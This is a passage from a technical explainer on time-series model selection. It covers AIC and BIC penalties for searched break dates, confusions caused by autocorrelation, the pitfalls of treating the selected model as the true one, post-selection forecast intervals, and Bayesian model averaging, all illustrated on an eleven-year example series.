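The data, fitted curves and forecasts are the same in both rows. With a fixed date, both AIC and BIC favor the kink. With a searched date, AIC still favors the kink but BIC favors the line. AICc favors the line in both cases because eleven observations are very few for estimating four or five parameters. A forecaster who searched for the date but forgot to count it as a parameter would report that both AIC and BIC favor the kink by a fairly comfortable margin.

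Counting the date as one parameter may still penalize the model too little, because the likelihood of a jump model lacks the smooth peak that AIC and BIC assume. Moving the date past an observation switches that observation to the other regime, so the likelihood changes in steps. If there was no break, the date also has no true value to estimate.

Ninomiya (2015), in *Change-point model selection via AIC*, derived the AIC penalty for a break date. Suppose the level jumped at observation 50. As the assumed date moves away from 50 in either direction, the log-likelihood follows a random walk with downward drift, falling on average but sometimes rising because of noise. The forecaster picks the date with the highest log-likelihood, which in large samples is on average 1.5 above the value at the true date. On new data, the log-likelihood at the chosen date is on average 1.5 lower than at the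 true date. The original log-likelihood therefore overstates the fit to new data by 3 for each break date, compared with 1 for an ordinary parameter. AIC doubles these amounts, so the penalty is 6 for each break date and 2 for every other parameter. Ninomiya derived this for jumps that are hard to detect. He argues that these are the cases that matter, since a large jump is detected under any penalty.

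The difference in practice is large. Ninomiya simulated series without any break and let each version of AIC choose between no break and one.

| Possible break | Observations | False breaks: date charged as one parameter | False breaks: date charged as three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 50 | 49% | 9% |
| Noise variance | 400 | 69% | 16% |
| Autoregressive coefficient | 50 | 28% | 3% |
| Autoregressive coefficient | 400 | 52% | 9% |

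The rates rise with the length of the series, n, because a longer series offers more dates to search. If the break can be arbitrarily close to either end, the improvement in fit from the best false jump grows only about as fast as 2 ln ln n, but it grows without bound and eventually exceeds any fixed penalty.

The heavier penalty also makes corrected AIC miss some real breaks. When the noise standard deviation rose from 0.9 to 1.1 halfway through 50 observations, corrected AIC found the change 16% of the time and plain AIC 60%. But plain AIC also found a change 49% of the time when there was none, so its detections are weak evidence of a break. In series of 400 observations with three moderate breaks, plain AIC chose the right number of breaks in 26% of samples and five or more in 45%. Corrected AIC chose the right number in 81% and BIC in 82%, and corrected AIC's fitted distributions were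 slightly closer to the truth than BIC's.

BIC has a similar history. In 1988 Yi-Ching Yao counted each date as one ordinary parameter, with a penalty of ln n, and proved that this criterion finds the right number of level shifts in large samples with normal noise. In 2007 Nancy Zhang and David Siegmund derived a modified BIC from the Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj (2010), in *Model Selection Criteria in Multivariate Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, derived a penalty of 2 ln n for each date in regressions. If a break could have happened at any of n dates, each has a prior probability of about 1/n. BIC is −2 times a log probability, so this prior gives a penalty of −2 ln(1/n), or 2 ln n. Their criterion therefore chooses no more breaks than Yao's, and often fewer.

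*The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) reports that some Bayesian-type penalties, when comparing models with the same number of breaks, favour those with breaks close together. The same review reports that plain AIC often substantially overestimates the number of breaks and that analysts use it less than BIC for this purpose.

The eleven-year series shows how much the penalty for extra parameters matters. A model with a jump improves the fit term by 8.24 compared with the straight line, but it adds a new level, a new slope and a break date.

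| Criterion | Charge for the date | Total charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, ordinary | 2 | 6.0 | Jump by 2.2 |
| AIC, Ninomiya's charge | 6 | 10.0 | Line by 1.8 |
| BIC, Yao's charge | 2.4 | 7.2 | Jump by 1.0 |
| BIC, Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj's charge | 4.8 | 9.6 | Line by 1.4 |

Neither correction was worked out for trends or for series this short, so the last column is a rough guide, but it suggests that the jump's close fit comes mostly from the search. AICc's penalty is far heavier and puts the line ahead by 15.

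The date of a kink causes fewer problems than the date of a jump. Moving a kink by a year changes the fitted values only slightly, so if the two slopes really differ, the likelihood has a smooth peak and AIC's usual penalty of 2 for the date is about right in large samples. If the slopes do not differ, the date again has no true value and the usual theory fails. For the eleven-year series, the fairest simple score is therefore the one that counts two extra parameters, and on that score the straight line and the kinked line are almost tied.

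### Breaks and autocorrelation

The scores above assume independent noise. In many time series, high values tend to follow high values. This pattern, called autocorrelation, keeps the series above its mean for a while and then below it. A model with several level shifts can fit these stretches closely even if the mean never changed.

If the noise is a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ, the average of many readings has a variance (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times as large as it would with independent readings. This ratio is 3 when φ is 0.5, so an analyst who assumes independence overstates the evidence for a shift about threefold. In the eleven-year series, the residuals from the line have an autocorrelation of almost exactly zero, but with so few years the standard error of that estimate is about 0.3. If the true autocorrelation were 0.5, the kink's improvement of 4.7 would shrink to about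 1.6, less than AIC's penalty for the change in slope alone.

Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj simulated 120 observations from a weakly autocorrelated series whose correct model has one past value and no break. Each criterion could choose up to four past values and up to five breaks, with regimes as short as six observations. Plain AIC never chose the correct model. It chose five breaks and no past values in 46% of samples, and plain BIC did the same in 40%. Plain BIC chose the correct model in 16% of samples, compared with 80% for the version with a penalty of 2 ln n for each break date. With 300 observations, these rates rose to 79% and 97%. When each regime had to cover at least 15% of the series, plain BIC chose the correct model in 53% of the 120-observation samples.

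A recent climate dispute shows the same confusion. Grantham and colleagues fitted separate trends to global mean temperature before and after 2015, and the fitted rate of warming rose from about 0.015 to 0.021 °C a year. This increase is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for autocorrelation in the noise, estimated at about 0.53, although some people have read it as a surge. It would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. The change they date to 1974 is much bigger, from 0.0037 to 0.02 °C a year.

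Grantham and colleagues treat this as model selection. The analyst looks for the combination of break dates with the lowest BIC, while also estimating trends, seasonal patterns and autocorrelation. A series of 11 observations has 1,024 possible sets of jumps and one of 120 has more than 10³⁵, so for models this rich the analyst needs a shortcut. Their method starts by allowing a change at every date and penalizing the total size of the changes, which shrinks many of them to zero. It then repeats the fit with a heavier penalty on small changes and a lighter one on large changes, until only a few remain. The method can also include autocorrelation, which may explain patterns that would otherwise be attributed to extra breaks.

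The confusion also runs the other way, because a break can make a series look like a random walk. In a random walk with drift,

Xₜ = Xₜ₋₁ + b + εₜ

every shock changes the level permanently. Economists say that such a series has a unit root, because the coefficient on the previous value is exactly 1. Now take a series with independent noise around a level that shifts once, halfway through, by six noise standard deviations. An analyst who assumes a constant level will find that the series stays below its mean for the first half and above it for the second. The autocorrelation between neighbouring values is about 0.9, although the noise has none at all.

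Pierre Perron made this argument in 1989 about economic series such as national output. Wang and Zivot describe his results, and similar ones by Peter Rappoport and Lucrezia Reichlin, as evidence that many of these series are better modelled as stable variation around a broken trend than as random walks. Perron treated the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973 as known break dates. Later researchers chose the date from the data, which requires stronger evidence for the same reason that a searched date needs a larger penalty. They still rejected the random walk for many series, including the output of many countries, and studies that allowed two or more breaks found further support for broken trends.

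The choice of model greatly affects the width of a forecast. For the eleven-year series, a random walk with drift forecasts 20.6 for year 16, practically the same as the line. But its yearly shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.85 and accumulate, so after five years the noise alone has a standard deviation of 1.9, while around the line it stays at 0.6. A broken trend has the same narrow noise as the line, but its slope could also break again.

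### How often BIC is right

Aghaei and colleagues tested how well the scores distinguish one trend from two in realistic conditions. They used yearly temperatures from 1950 to 2021 at about 20,000 points across the world's land, from a reconstruction that combines observations with a weather model. They simulated 70-year series with year-to-year variation of 0.45 °C, which is typical of Potsdam in Germany. Half the simulations had no change of trend, and in the rest the temperature was flat for 35 years and then rose at 4 °C a century.

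When the breakpoint's date was counted as one ordinary parameter, BIC chose two slopes in 85% of the series that had two. For series with one slope, it chose correctly 88% of the time at the level of autocorrelation the researchers consider realistic for temperature, and less often when autocorrelation was stronger. AIC tended to favour two slopes whether or not there were two, so the researchers relied on BIC and a separate significance test.

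With an error rate of 12%, BIC alone would report a change of trend at about 2,400 of the 20,000 land points even if none had one. The chance that a reported break is real depends on how common breaks are. It is 88% if half of all series have a break, but 44% if only one in ten does. The simulated break was also large, adding 1.4 °C by the end of the series, or about three times the yearly variation. Smaller changes would be missed more often.

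Even when BIC correctly selects two slopes, the estimated date of the change is imprecise. In these simulations, it was within 5 years of the true date half the time and within 8 years 80% of the time. In series with no change, the best-fitting dates clustered at the first and last years, where a short segment can fit a few noisy readings. The researchers therefore allowed only dates at least ten years from either end. That rule also prevents the method from finding a recent change, the kind forecasters most need to know about.

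The starting year can also change the result. For temperatures measured in Potsdam, the two-slope model places the change in 1986 whether the data begin in 1930 or 1950, with nearly the same slopes. When the data begin in 1970, the best-fitting date and slopes are different, and a single straight line has a better BIC than the two-slope model.

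## What goes wrong when the best-scoring model is treated as the true one?

Treating the model with the lowest AIC or BIC as the true one can cause three problems for a forecaster. The model may have scored best only because it fits noise in the data (overfitting). All the candidate models may be badly wrong, in which case the best-scoring one is a poor guide too (misspecification). The forecast intervals may also be too narrow, because the formulas for them don't account for the search among models.

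*Model uncertainty and forecast accuracy* (1996) points out that time series analysts rarely specify a model in advance and instead build it step by step from the series. This makes them especially vulnerable to these failures.

### Overfitting

Suppose a forecaster has 60 observations and a list of candidate terms that are unrelated to the series and to each other. Each term has a 16% chance of being included under AIC and a 4% chance under BIC. The chance of including at least one rises quickly with the length of the list.

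| Useless terms tried | At least one gets in: AIC | At least one gets in: BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 20% |
| 10 | 82% | 36% |
| 20 | 97% | 59% |

Draper describes an experiment by Adams (1991) that measured how misleading such a search can be. Adams simulated regression data in which the outcome had no relation to any of the predictors, with 10 to 70 observations and 5 to 30 predictors. He then analysed the data with 114 combinations of common steps: deleting outliers, transforming the outcome or the predictors, and selecting predictors with a stepwise algorithm or with Mallows's Cp, a close relative of AIC. For each final model he calculated the p-value of its overall fit, which is the probability of a fit at least that good if the predictors were useless. Since they were useless, the p-values should have averaged 0.5. Under the most opportunistic strategies the average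 was well below 0.001, and every strategy that selected predictors had an average below 0.01. Some of the worst strategies resembled textbook advice, which Draper found "disquieting".

Searching over break dates is the same kind of search, and a false break does the most harm near the end of the series. If the model fits separate lines before and after the break, the forecast depends only on the readings after it. The table shows the standard error of the fitted line ten steps beyond the data, in units of the noise standard deviation. It is calculated for a series of 30 readings that really follows one straight line with independent noise.

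| Readings after the last break | Standard error ten steps ahead |
|---|---|
| 30 (no break) | 0.55 |
| 15 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 5.2 |

These figures assume that the forecaster fixed the date without looking at the data. A date chosen by searching the data does worse, because the search picks the stretch where the noise looks most like a new trend.

In the eleven-year series from the previous section, a forecaster who had only the first eight years and searched for a kink would have put it at year 6, with a new slope of 1.5 a year that depended mainly on the readings for years 7 and 8. The kink model and the straight line would have had almost equal AIC scores. For year 11, the kink model forecast 17.2 and the straight line 14.9, and the actual value was 15.6. Over years 9 to 11, the typical error (root mean square) was 1.1 for the kink model and 0.8 for the straight line.

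This comparison is a hold-out test, in which the forecaster fits the models to the early part of a series and tests them on the rest. Cross-validation repeats the test with different parts held out. In a time series, the held-out part should come after the data used for fitting, so the forecaster moves the cut-off forward step by step and forecasts from each one. With random splits, the fitting data would include readings from later than the test readings, as well as near-copies of them, because neighbouring readings resemble each other.

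A hold-out test in time order removes the advantage that a flexible model gets from being judged on the data it was fitted to. It can also measure errors at the horizon the forecaster cares about, which AIC does not do for trends. But it leaves less data for fitting. The three errors for years 9 to 11 all come from one fitted model, so they amount to little more than a single trial. Draper notes that cross-validation may be infeasible in small samples, where structural uncertainty is greatest. If a forecaster tries fifty structures and keeps the one with the best hold-out score, that score will be too optimistic. The test also can't reveal much about a break during the last few years, since those are the years it holds back.

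### Instability of the winner

The previous section showed that the best structure for Potsdam's temperatures depends on the starting year. Breiman (1996) studied this kind of sensitivity in regression in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*. He called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can greatly change the models it produces. Choosing a subset of predictors is unstable because altering a single observation can change which subset fits best.

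Choosing between a line and a kink has the same weakness. With all eleven years of data, the kink has the better AIC by 0.7. If the reading for year 6 had been 10.0 instead of 9.4, a change of about one noise standard deviation, the line would have the better AIC by 0.3. The selected model's forecast for year 31 would then fall from 40.0 to 35.6, although the new reading moves the fitted line by only 0.05.

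Breiman measured the harm from instability as predictive loss, the difference between the error of the model an analyst selects and that of the model the analyst would select with unlimited test data. He compared subset selection with ridge regression, which keeps all the predictors but limits the total size of their coefficients, so that a small change in the data changes the fit only slightly. The best subset model often had a lower error than the best ridge model, but subset selection still predicted worse because the analyst could not reliably find that best subset. Breiman also reported that criteria of the AIC type select poorly when the sample is only moderately large compared with the number of variables, and that leave-one-out cross-validation, which AIC resembles in large samples, chose the number of predictors less accurately than leaving out many observations at a time.

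His remedy was to repeat the whole selection many times, adding new random noise to the outcomes each time, and average the resulting predictions. In *Bagging Predictors* (1994) he had obtained a similar effect by drawing bootstrap samples, which are new datasets made by sampling from the original observations with replacement. He found that averaging helps unstable methods but does little for stable ones. Averaging smooths the jump from 40.0 to 35.6, but it leaves the forecaster without a single model to explain and cannot correct a fault that all the models share.

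### Misspecification

AIC and BIC only compare candidates with each other, so the model with the lowest score may still describe the series poorly. *Akaike-type criteria and the reliability of inference* (Spanos, 2010) gives an example that Spanos had first analysed with Deborah Mayo in *Methodology in Practice* (2004). He regressed the population of the United States from 1955 to 1989 on an undisclosed predictor. The straight-line fit explained 99.5% of the variance, and the slope was 79 times its standard error. When he fitted polynomials up to the fifth degree, AIC, BIC and a third criterion all selected the fourth-degree model.

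Spanos then tested the assumptions behind the straight-line regression. The residuals were not independent (p = 0.015), and the coefficients were not constant over time (p below 0.001). The polynomials left out the same features, so no choice among them could have been sound. When he included a time trend and the population of the two previous years, the residual standard deviation fell from about 1.8 million people to 0.15 million, and the predictor was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.93). According to the blog post *Misspecification Tests* (2012), the predictor was the number of pairs of shoes his grandmother owned, which had increased steadily for 35 years, as had the population.

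The agreement between the criteria didn't protect against error, because they all use the same likelihood, and that likelihood was wrong. Even mild dependence between readings can make a test unreliable. Spanos calculates that if every pair among 100 readings has a correlation of 0.1, a test meant to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejects it 32% of the time.

Comparing the scores of a straight line and a line with a breakpoint doesn't reveal that the series may really be a random walk. Choosing the wrong model can also suggest the wrong cause. Papaioannou, Papaioannou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* that these two models lead to completely different interpretations of the same series, and that each extra breakpoint invites another explanation of what drove the change.

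Diagnostic checks address this failure. The forecaster plots and tests the residuals for leftover patterns, such as autocorrelation, changing variance or a drifting mean. A failed check shows that the list of models needs a new kind of structure. Passing is weaker evidence that the list is adequate, especially in a short series. In the eleven-year series, the checks would usually miss an autocorrelation of 0.5. Each repair made after a failed check also extends the search on the same data.

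Even when the candidates include an adequate model, a criterion may not select it. When Spanos applied the criteria to the wider family of models, BIC selected the adequate one, but AIC selected a larger one with a cubic trend. He regards BIC's success as luck. With 35 observations and two extra parameters, choosing by AIC is equivalent to a test that wrongly rejects the smaller model 18% of the time, compared with 4.7% for BIC. These rates change with the sample size and the number of parameters, and analysts rarely calculate them.

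### False confidence

A forecaster can have a good list of candidate models and still report intervals that are too narrow. Suppose the firm's six monthly orders follow a straight line, possibly with zero slope, plus noise with a known standard deviation of 2. The forecaster uses AIC to choose between a constant level and a line. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that would contain the outcome.

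| True slope (orders per month) | Slope in standard errors | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93% | 91% |
| 0.48 | 1 | 90% | 38% |
| 0.96 | 2 | 88% | 70% |
| 1.43 | 3 | 92% | 92% |

The worst case is a slope large enough to matter a year ahead but too small to detect reliably. With a true slope of 0.48, AIC selects the constant-level model 65% of the time. The forecaster then reports an interval of about 4.2 either side of the average, but expected orders a year later are about 7 above that average. Only about one in ten of these intervals contains the outcome. One month ahead, the slope has had little time to raise orders, so coverage is much closer to 95%.

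Selecting the line causes a different error, because the selected slopes tend to be too steep. AIC selects the line only when the estimated slope is at least 1.4 standard errors from zero. When the true slope is 1 standard error, the selected estimates average 2.0 standard errors. In a 1995 paper, Chatfield listed such biases, along with overly narrow prediction intervals, among the effects of building a model from the data. He said there might be no simple general cure and recommended collecting new data wherever possible.

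If the forecaster also has to estimate the noise, the estimate tends to be too small. *On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments* (2017) traces the failure of intervals after selection by AIC or BIC to cases where the selected model contains all the right variables and some useless ones. A useless variable is included when it reduces the residuals by enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it. This is more likely in samples where the larger model's residuals are small by chance, and the forecaster then uses those residuals to set the width of the interval.

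### Bootstrapping the search

One remedy is to repeat the selection on simulated data and see how much the forecasts vary. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressions* (1998) used this idea to make its intervals include uncertainty about how many past values an autoregression needs. Lu and Wang (2020), in *Bootstrap Prediction Interval for ARMA Models with Unknown Orders*, applied it to autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) models, whose orders are the numbers of past values and past noise terms that each value depends on.

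Lu and Wang's method first fits a long autoregression to the series and simulates 1,000 artificial series from it. It then selects an order for each one using a bootstrap version of AIC. Next, it simulates forecast errors from the selected orders, using each order in proportion to how often it was selected, and sets the forecast interval from the spread of those errors. Lu and Wang compared this with the usual practice of choosing one order by AIC and keeping it. These are their results for 95% intervals when the true model had one past value, one past noise term, and normal noise with standard deviation 1.

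| Observations | One order from AIC: coverage | Interval length | Orders bootstrapped: coverage | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.9% | 4.55 | 98.7% | 6.51 |
| 50 | 90.4% | 3.96 | 96.6% | 4.47 |
| 100 | 93.0% | 3.65 | 97.4% | 4.45 |
| 200 | 93.0% | 4.99 | 97.2% | 5.59 |
| 400 | 97.0% | 4.36 | 97.8% | 4.62 |

With 25 observations and noise that had more extreme values than the normal distribution, coverage was 87.0% for intervals based on one order and 93.4% for bootstrap intervals. The shortfall was largest when the true order was low, which Lu and Wang attribute to AIC's tendency to choose too high an order. The bootstrap mostly removed the shortfall but often overcorrected, and its intervals were 43% longer in the smallest sample.

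The figures are rough. Lu and Wang simulated the test values with the fitted coefficients instead of the true ones, so their coverage rates leave out errors in those coefficients and are probably too high. The interval lengths also rise and fall irregularly with the sample size, as they would if each row came from very few simulated series. The figures are for one-step forecasts, where the table for the firm's orders also shows only a small shortfall.

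The bootstrap reproduces only the features of the model used to simulate the data. Series simulated from an autoregression with constant coefficients have no breaks, so the bootstrap cannot reveal uncertainty about a break. It also requires a selection procedure that a program can repeat. Faraway objects in *Data Splitting Strategies for Reducing the Effect of Model Selection on Inference* that much real analysis does not work this way, because analysts look at graphs to decide what to do next.

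Splitting the data avoids that difficulty, because the analyst can explore the first part freely and calculate the interval from the second. Faraway tested several versions. In one, the analyst selected the model on the first part and estimated its parameters and forecast error on the second. In another, the analyst selected the model on the first part but used all the data for everything else. None did better than using all the data for every task. The intervals may describe the error more accurately, but a model chosen or estimated from less data has larger errors. Faraway's simulations used independent observations. He notes that analysts cannot split a time series at random, and that splitting it by date is a different exercise.

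Another option is to skip selection and always fit the largest model. A forecaster who always fits the line to the firm's orders has 95% coverage whatever the slope is. Draper, commenting on the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, fitted a regression for body fat with all 13 predictors to part of a sample of 251 people. Its 90% intervals contained 86% of the held-out outcomes, better than any standard selection method tried in the tutorial. In simulated data with the same structure and ten times as many people, the intervals contained 89%. This approach does not work for breakpoint models, because the largest one has a break at every date and fits every reading exactly.

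### Leeb and Pötscher's result

Selecting a model changes the distribution of an estimate, but Leeb and Pötscher (2005) argue in *Model Selection and Inference* that nobody can reliably calculate this change and widen the interval to match.

After selection by AIC, the firm's estimated slope is either exactly zero, because the constant level won, or at least 1.4 standard errors from zero. *Statistical Inference After Model Selection* calls such distributions mixtures. The probability that the estimate is zero is 84% if the true slope is 0 and 28% if it is 2 standard errors. An unselected estimate of 1 standard error is quite compatible with either slope, so we cannot tell from the data which probability is right. More data shrink the standard error and make a slope that was once hard to detect obvious, but the same problem then arises for a smaller slope that is 1 or 2 of the new standard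 errors from zero.

Leeb and Pötscher prove that no method of estimating the distribution is uniformly consistent. At every sample size, however large, each method is still badly wrong for some true parameter values. The bootstrap, for example, simulates from estimated parameters as if they were true, so it calculates the weight on zero from the estimate of 1. A similar result holds for estimates that average two models instead of choosing one.

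A consistent criterion such as BIC does not remove the problem, even in large samples. With 5,000 observations and a true slope of 2 standard errors, BIC omits the slope so often that a 95% interval calculated from the selected model contains the true value only 15% of the time, compared with 70% under AIC.

The theorem rules out knowing the distribution accurately, but it does not rule out intervals that are wide enough in every case. If the trend really is straight, the straight-line model's interval for the firm's orders a year ahead is one such interval. It extends 14 orders either side of the forecast, compared with 4 for the constant-level model.

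## How does Bayesian model averaging weigh competing models?

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) keeps every candidate structure in the forecast, so there is no selection step to distort the estimates afterwards. The weight on each structure is its posterior probability, which is its marginal likelihood times its prior probability, divided by the total of these products over all the structures:

p(Sᵢ | x) = p(x | Sᵢ) p(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ p(x | Sⱼ) p(Sⱼ)

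The total cancels when the forecaster compares two structures:

p(S₁ | x) / p(S₂ | x) = [p(x | S₁) / p(x | S₂)] × [p(S₁) / p(S₂)]

The posterior odds are the Bayes factor times the prior odds. If a line and a constant level were equally likely beforehand and the Bayes factor is 3 in favour of the line, the line has a probability of 75%. The point forecast is the average of the structures' own forecasts, weighted by these probabilities:

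E(y | x) = Σᵢ E(y | x, Sᵢ) p(Sᵢ | x)

Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, explain that these formulas assume the data arise in three stages. A structure is drawn according to the prior probabilities, parameter values are drawn from that structure's prior, and the data are then generated from the structure with those values. A structure's posterior probability is the probability, given the data, that it was the one drawn in the first stage.

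Under these assumptions, the averaged forecast has the smallest expected squared error. Choosing the most probable structure is best only when the goal is to identify the right structure and a near miss counts for nothing. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2017) argues that most questions economists ask, such as what inflation will be next year, are not about any particular model, so there is no reason to make the answer depend on one.

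### How the marginal likelihood penalizes flexibility

BMA has no separate penalty for extra parameters, because the marginal likelihood already includes one. Every model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the data sets that could have occurred. A flexible model gives some probability to many different data sets, so it has less left for each.

Ten yes-or-no outcomes illustrate this. One model fixes the chance of a "yes" at one half, so each of the 1,024 possible sequences has a probability of 1/1,024. A more flexible model treats the chance as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible beforehand. The table shows the probability of a sequence under the flexible model divided by its probability under the fixed model, first with the chance set at its best-fitting value and then with the likelihood averaged over the prior.

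| "Yes" outcomes out of ten | Ratio of best fits | Ratio of marginal likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 93 |

The flexible model always fits at least as well, but it has the lower marginal likelihood when the outcomes are fairly even, because it also assigned probability to lopsided sequences that did not occur. With eight or more "yes" outcomes, its fit is enough better to give it the higher marginal likelihood.

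The size of the penalty comes from rearranging Bayes' theorem. The following identity holds for any parameter values, including the maximum likelihood estimates θ̂:

ln p(x | S) = ln p(x | θ̂, S) − ln [p(θ̂ | x, S) / p(θ̂ | S)]

The last term, the penalty, is the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density at the best-fitting values. For the firm's six monthly orders, the prior for the constant level had a standard deviation of 10 and the posterior has one of about 0.8, so the posterior density at its peak is about 12 times the prior density there. The logarithm of 12 is 2.5, which doubles to the penalty of 5.0 given earlier for this parameter on the BIC scale. More data narrow the posterior further and raise the penalty. If the data provide no information about a parameter, it adds no penalty because its posterior is the same as its prior, whereas AIC and BIC still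 penalize it in full.

Clyde and George report that in 1995 Siddhartha Chib used this identity to compute marginal likelihoods. The analyst simulates the posterior, estimates its density at one well-supported point, and divides the likelihood times the prior at that point by the estimated density.

### Why the prior on parameters matters

The penalty depends on how wide the prior is. A very wide prior is a harmless way to express ignorance in most estimation problems, but it can ruin a comparison between model structures.

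Suppose the forecaster compares a constant level with a line for the six monthly orders, and the prior for the slope is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation w. The estimated slope is 0.8 with a standard error s of 0.48, so it is z = 1.67 standard errors from zero. The Bayes factor in favour of the line is

B = exp[(z² / 2) · w² / (w² + s²)] / √(1 + w² / s²)

The numerator increases with how much better the line fits and levels off as w grows, while the denominator keeps growing. The table assumes even prior odds.

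| Prior standard deviation of the slope | Estimated slope, if the line is right | Probability of the line | Averaged forecast a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 59% | 104.6 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 57% | 106.4 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 16% | 102.9 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 2% | 101.2 |

Widening the slope prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 leaves the estimated slope at 0.80 but cuts the probability of the line from 16% to 2%. This is the Lindley–Bartlett paradox, in which a vague enough prior favors the simpler model unless the estimate is extreme. Under the wider prior, growth of 50 orders a month is quite ordinary for a firm with about 100 orders, and most slopes that steep fit the data terribly. A completely flat prior has no fixed total probability, so it leaves the Bayes factor undefined.

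More data do not remove this dependence. Once the standard error is small compared with w, a prior ten times as wide divides the odds by ten, whether there are 60 observations or 60,000. If the line has a slope, the fit term eventually grows large enough that a factor of ten makes no difference. When the data support the structures about equally, that factor still decides which one gets more weight. Steel therefore warns that BMA weights are usually much more sensitive to the prior than the parameter estimates within a model are.

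In a large sample, the Bayes factor can also conflict with an ordinary significance test. If the estimated slope is 2 standard errors from zero, the test rejects a zero slope at the 5% level at any sample size. With 5,000 observations and BIC's penalty, the same estimate gives odds of nearly 10 to 1 in favour of a zero slope, because a slope that small is an unlikely draw from the prior.

Statisticians have proposed several default priors. Arnold Zellner's g-prior bases the width of the prior on how precisely the data can measure each coefficient, leaving the analyst only one number, g, to set. Clyde and George report that simulations and theory gradually showed that no single value of g works well everywhere. Analysts can instead put a prior on g, or use a small part of the data, called a training sample, to turn a vague prior into a reasonable one before comparing the models on the rest.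 These defaults make the results easier to reproduce, but the weights still depend on which default the analyst chooses.

### Approximate weights from BIC

BIC approximates −2 times the log of the marginal likelihood, so exp(−BIC/2) approximates the marginal likelihood itself, up to a constant that cancels. The weights are then

p(Sᵢ | x) ≈ exp(−BICᵢ/2) p(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−BICⱼ/2) p(Sⱼ)

The BIC approximation needs only the maximised likelihood of each structure, but it still implies a prior on the parameters that carries roughly as much information as a single observation.

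Clyde and George warn that when observations depend on each other, as they often do in time series, it is unclear what number to use for the sample size n. They also warn that the BIC approximation fails when the number of parameters grows with the sample, as it does if a longer series has more breakpoints. The online textbook chapter *Calculating the marginal likelihood* adds that BIC is a weak approximation in small and moderate samples, which includes a series of eleven years.

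### Weights for the eleven-year series

Suppose the forecaster considers a straight line and a line with one kink, and gives each a prior probability of one half. The kink could be in any year from 3 to 9, so the kinked line's one half is split equally among seven dates, and each gets one fourteenth.

With normal noise of unknown variance, the maximised likelihood is proportional to RSS^(−n/2), or RSS^(−11/2) here. The RSS is 2.120 for a kink at year 6 and 3.247 for the line, so the kink's likelihood is (3.247/2.120)^5.5, or 10.4, times the line's. BIC's penalty for the extra slope multiplies this by 1/√11, or 0.30, giving 3.1. But the forecaster did not know the date of the kink beforehand, so its likelihood must be averaged over all seven possible dates. That average is 4.7 times the line's likelihood, and multiplying it by 0.30 gives odds of 1.42 to 1 for a kink. The kink therefore has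 a probability of 0.59 and the line 0.41.

| Structure | RSS | Share of the kink's total | Posterior probability | Forecast, year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.25 | – | 0.41 | 20.5 |
| Kink at year 3 | 2.94 | 5% | 0.03 | 20.9 |
| Kink at year 4 | 2.35 | 18% | 0.11 | 21.3 |
| Kink at year 5 | 2.23 | 24% | 0.14 | 21.6 |
| Kink at year 6 | 2.12 | 32% | 0.19 | 22.0 |
| Kink at year 7 | 2.65 | 9% | 0.05 | 21.9 |
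| Kink at year 8 | 2.80 | 7% | 0.04 | 22.1 |
| Kink at year 9 | 2.94 | 5% | 0.03 | 22.5 |

The averaged forecast for year 16 is 21.3, between 20.5 from the line and 22.0 from the best-fitting kink. For year 31 it is 37.8, between 35.5 from the line and 40.0 from the kink. Year 6 has the lowest RSS but gets only about a third of the kink model's weight, so an analyst who reported it as the date of the break would have a 68% chance of being wrong even if there really was one kink.

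Averaging over the dates also determines the penalty for choosing the date by search. It cuts the evidence for a kink from 10.4 to 4.7, equivalent to a penalty of 1.6 on the BIC scale, compared with 2.4 if the date counts as an ordinary parameter. The penalty is small because several dates fit almost equally well. If only one of the seven had fitted, it would have been 2 ln 7, or 3.9. With n possible dates and a sharply defined break, it approaches 2 ln n, the penalty that Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj derived.

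The weights still depend on the priors. If the forecaster gave all eight rows of the table the same prior probability, a kink would have prior odds of 7 to 1 and a posterior probability of 0.91, and the averaged forecast for year 16 would rise to 21.7. BIC's implied prior for the change in slope has a standard deviation of about 0.6 a year at year 6. A prior ten times as wide would cut the probability of a kink to about 0.12 and the forecast to 20.7. All these forecasts lie within the range of forecasts from single structures, but they differ by as much as 1.0, which is nearly twice the standard deviation of the noise.

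Structures missing from the table, such as a jump, two kinks or a random walk, have a prior probability of zero. A later section covers what happens when none of the listed structures is right.

### When the number of breaks is unknown

With up to three kinks in years 3 to 9, there are 64 possible structures, and a program can evaluate every one. In this method, called enumeration, only the marginal likelihoods are approximate. It quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible break dates grows, since three breaks can fall among 600 months in about 36 million ways.

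Giving every structure the same prior probability is also a strong assumption when there are many structures. An eleven-year series has 1,024 possible sets of jumps, and giving each the same probability implies an expected five jumps and only a 1 in 1,024 chance of none. Analysts usually assign prior probabilities to the number of breaks first, then divide each probability among the possible dates.

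Occam's window, which David Madigan and Adrian Raftery proposed in 1994, shortens the list by dropping every structure whose posterior probability is far below that of the best one. The cutoff is often a factor of 20. In the eleven-year series all eight structures would stay, because the least probable kink model is only 13 times less probable than the line. A stricter version also drops any structure that contains a simpler and more probable one as a special case. The line is a special case of every kink model and is more probable than any one of them, so the stricter version would leave only the line, although the kink models together have a probability of 0.59.

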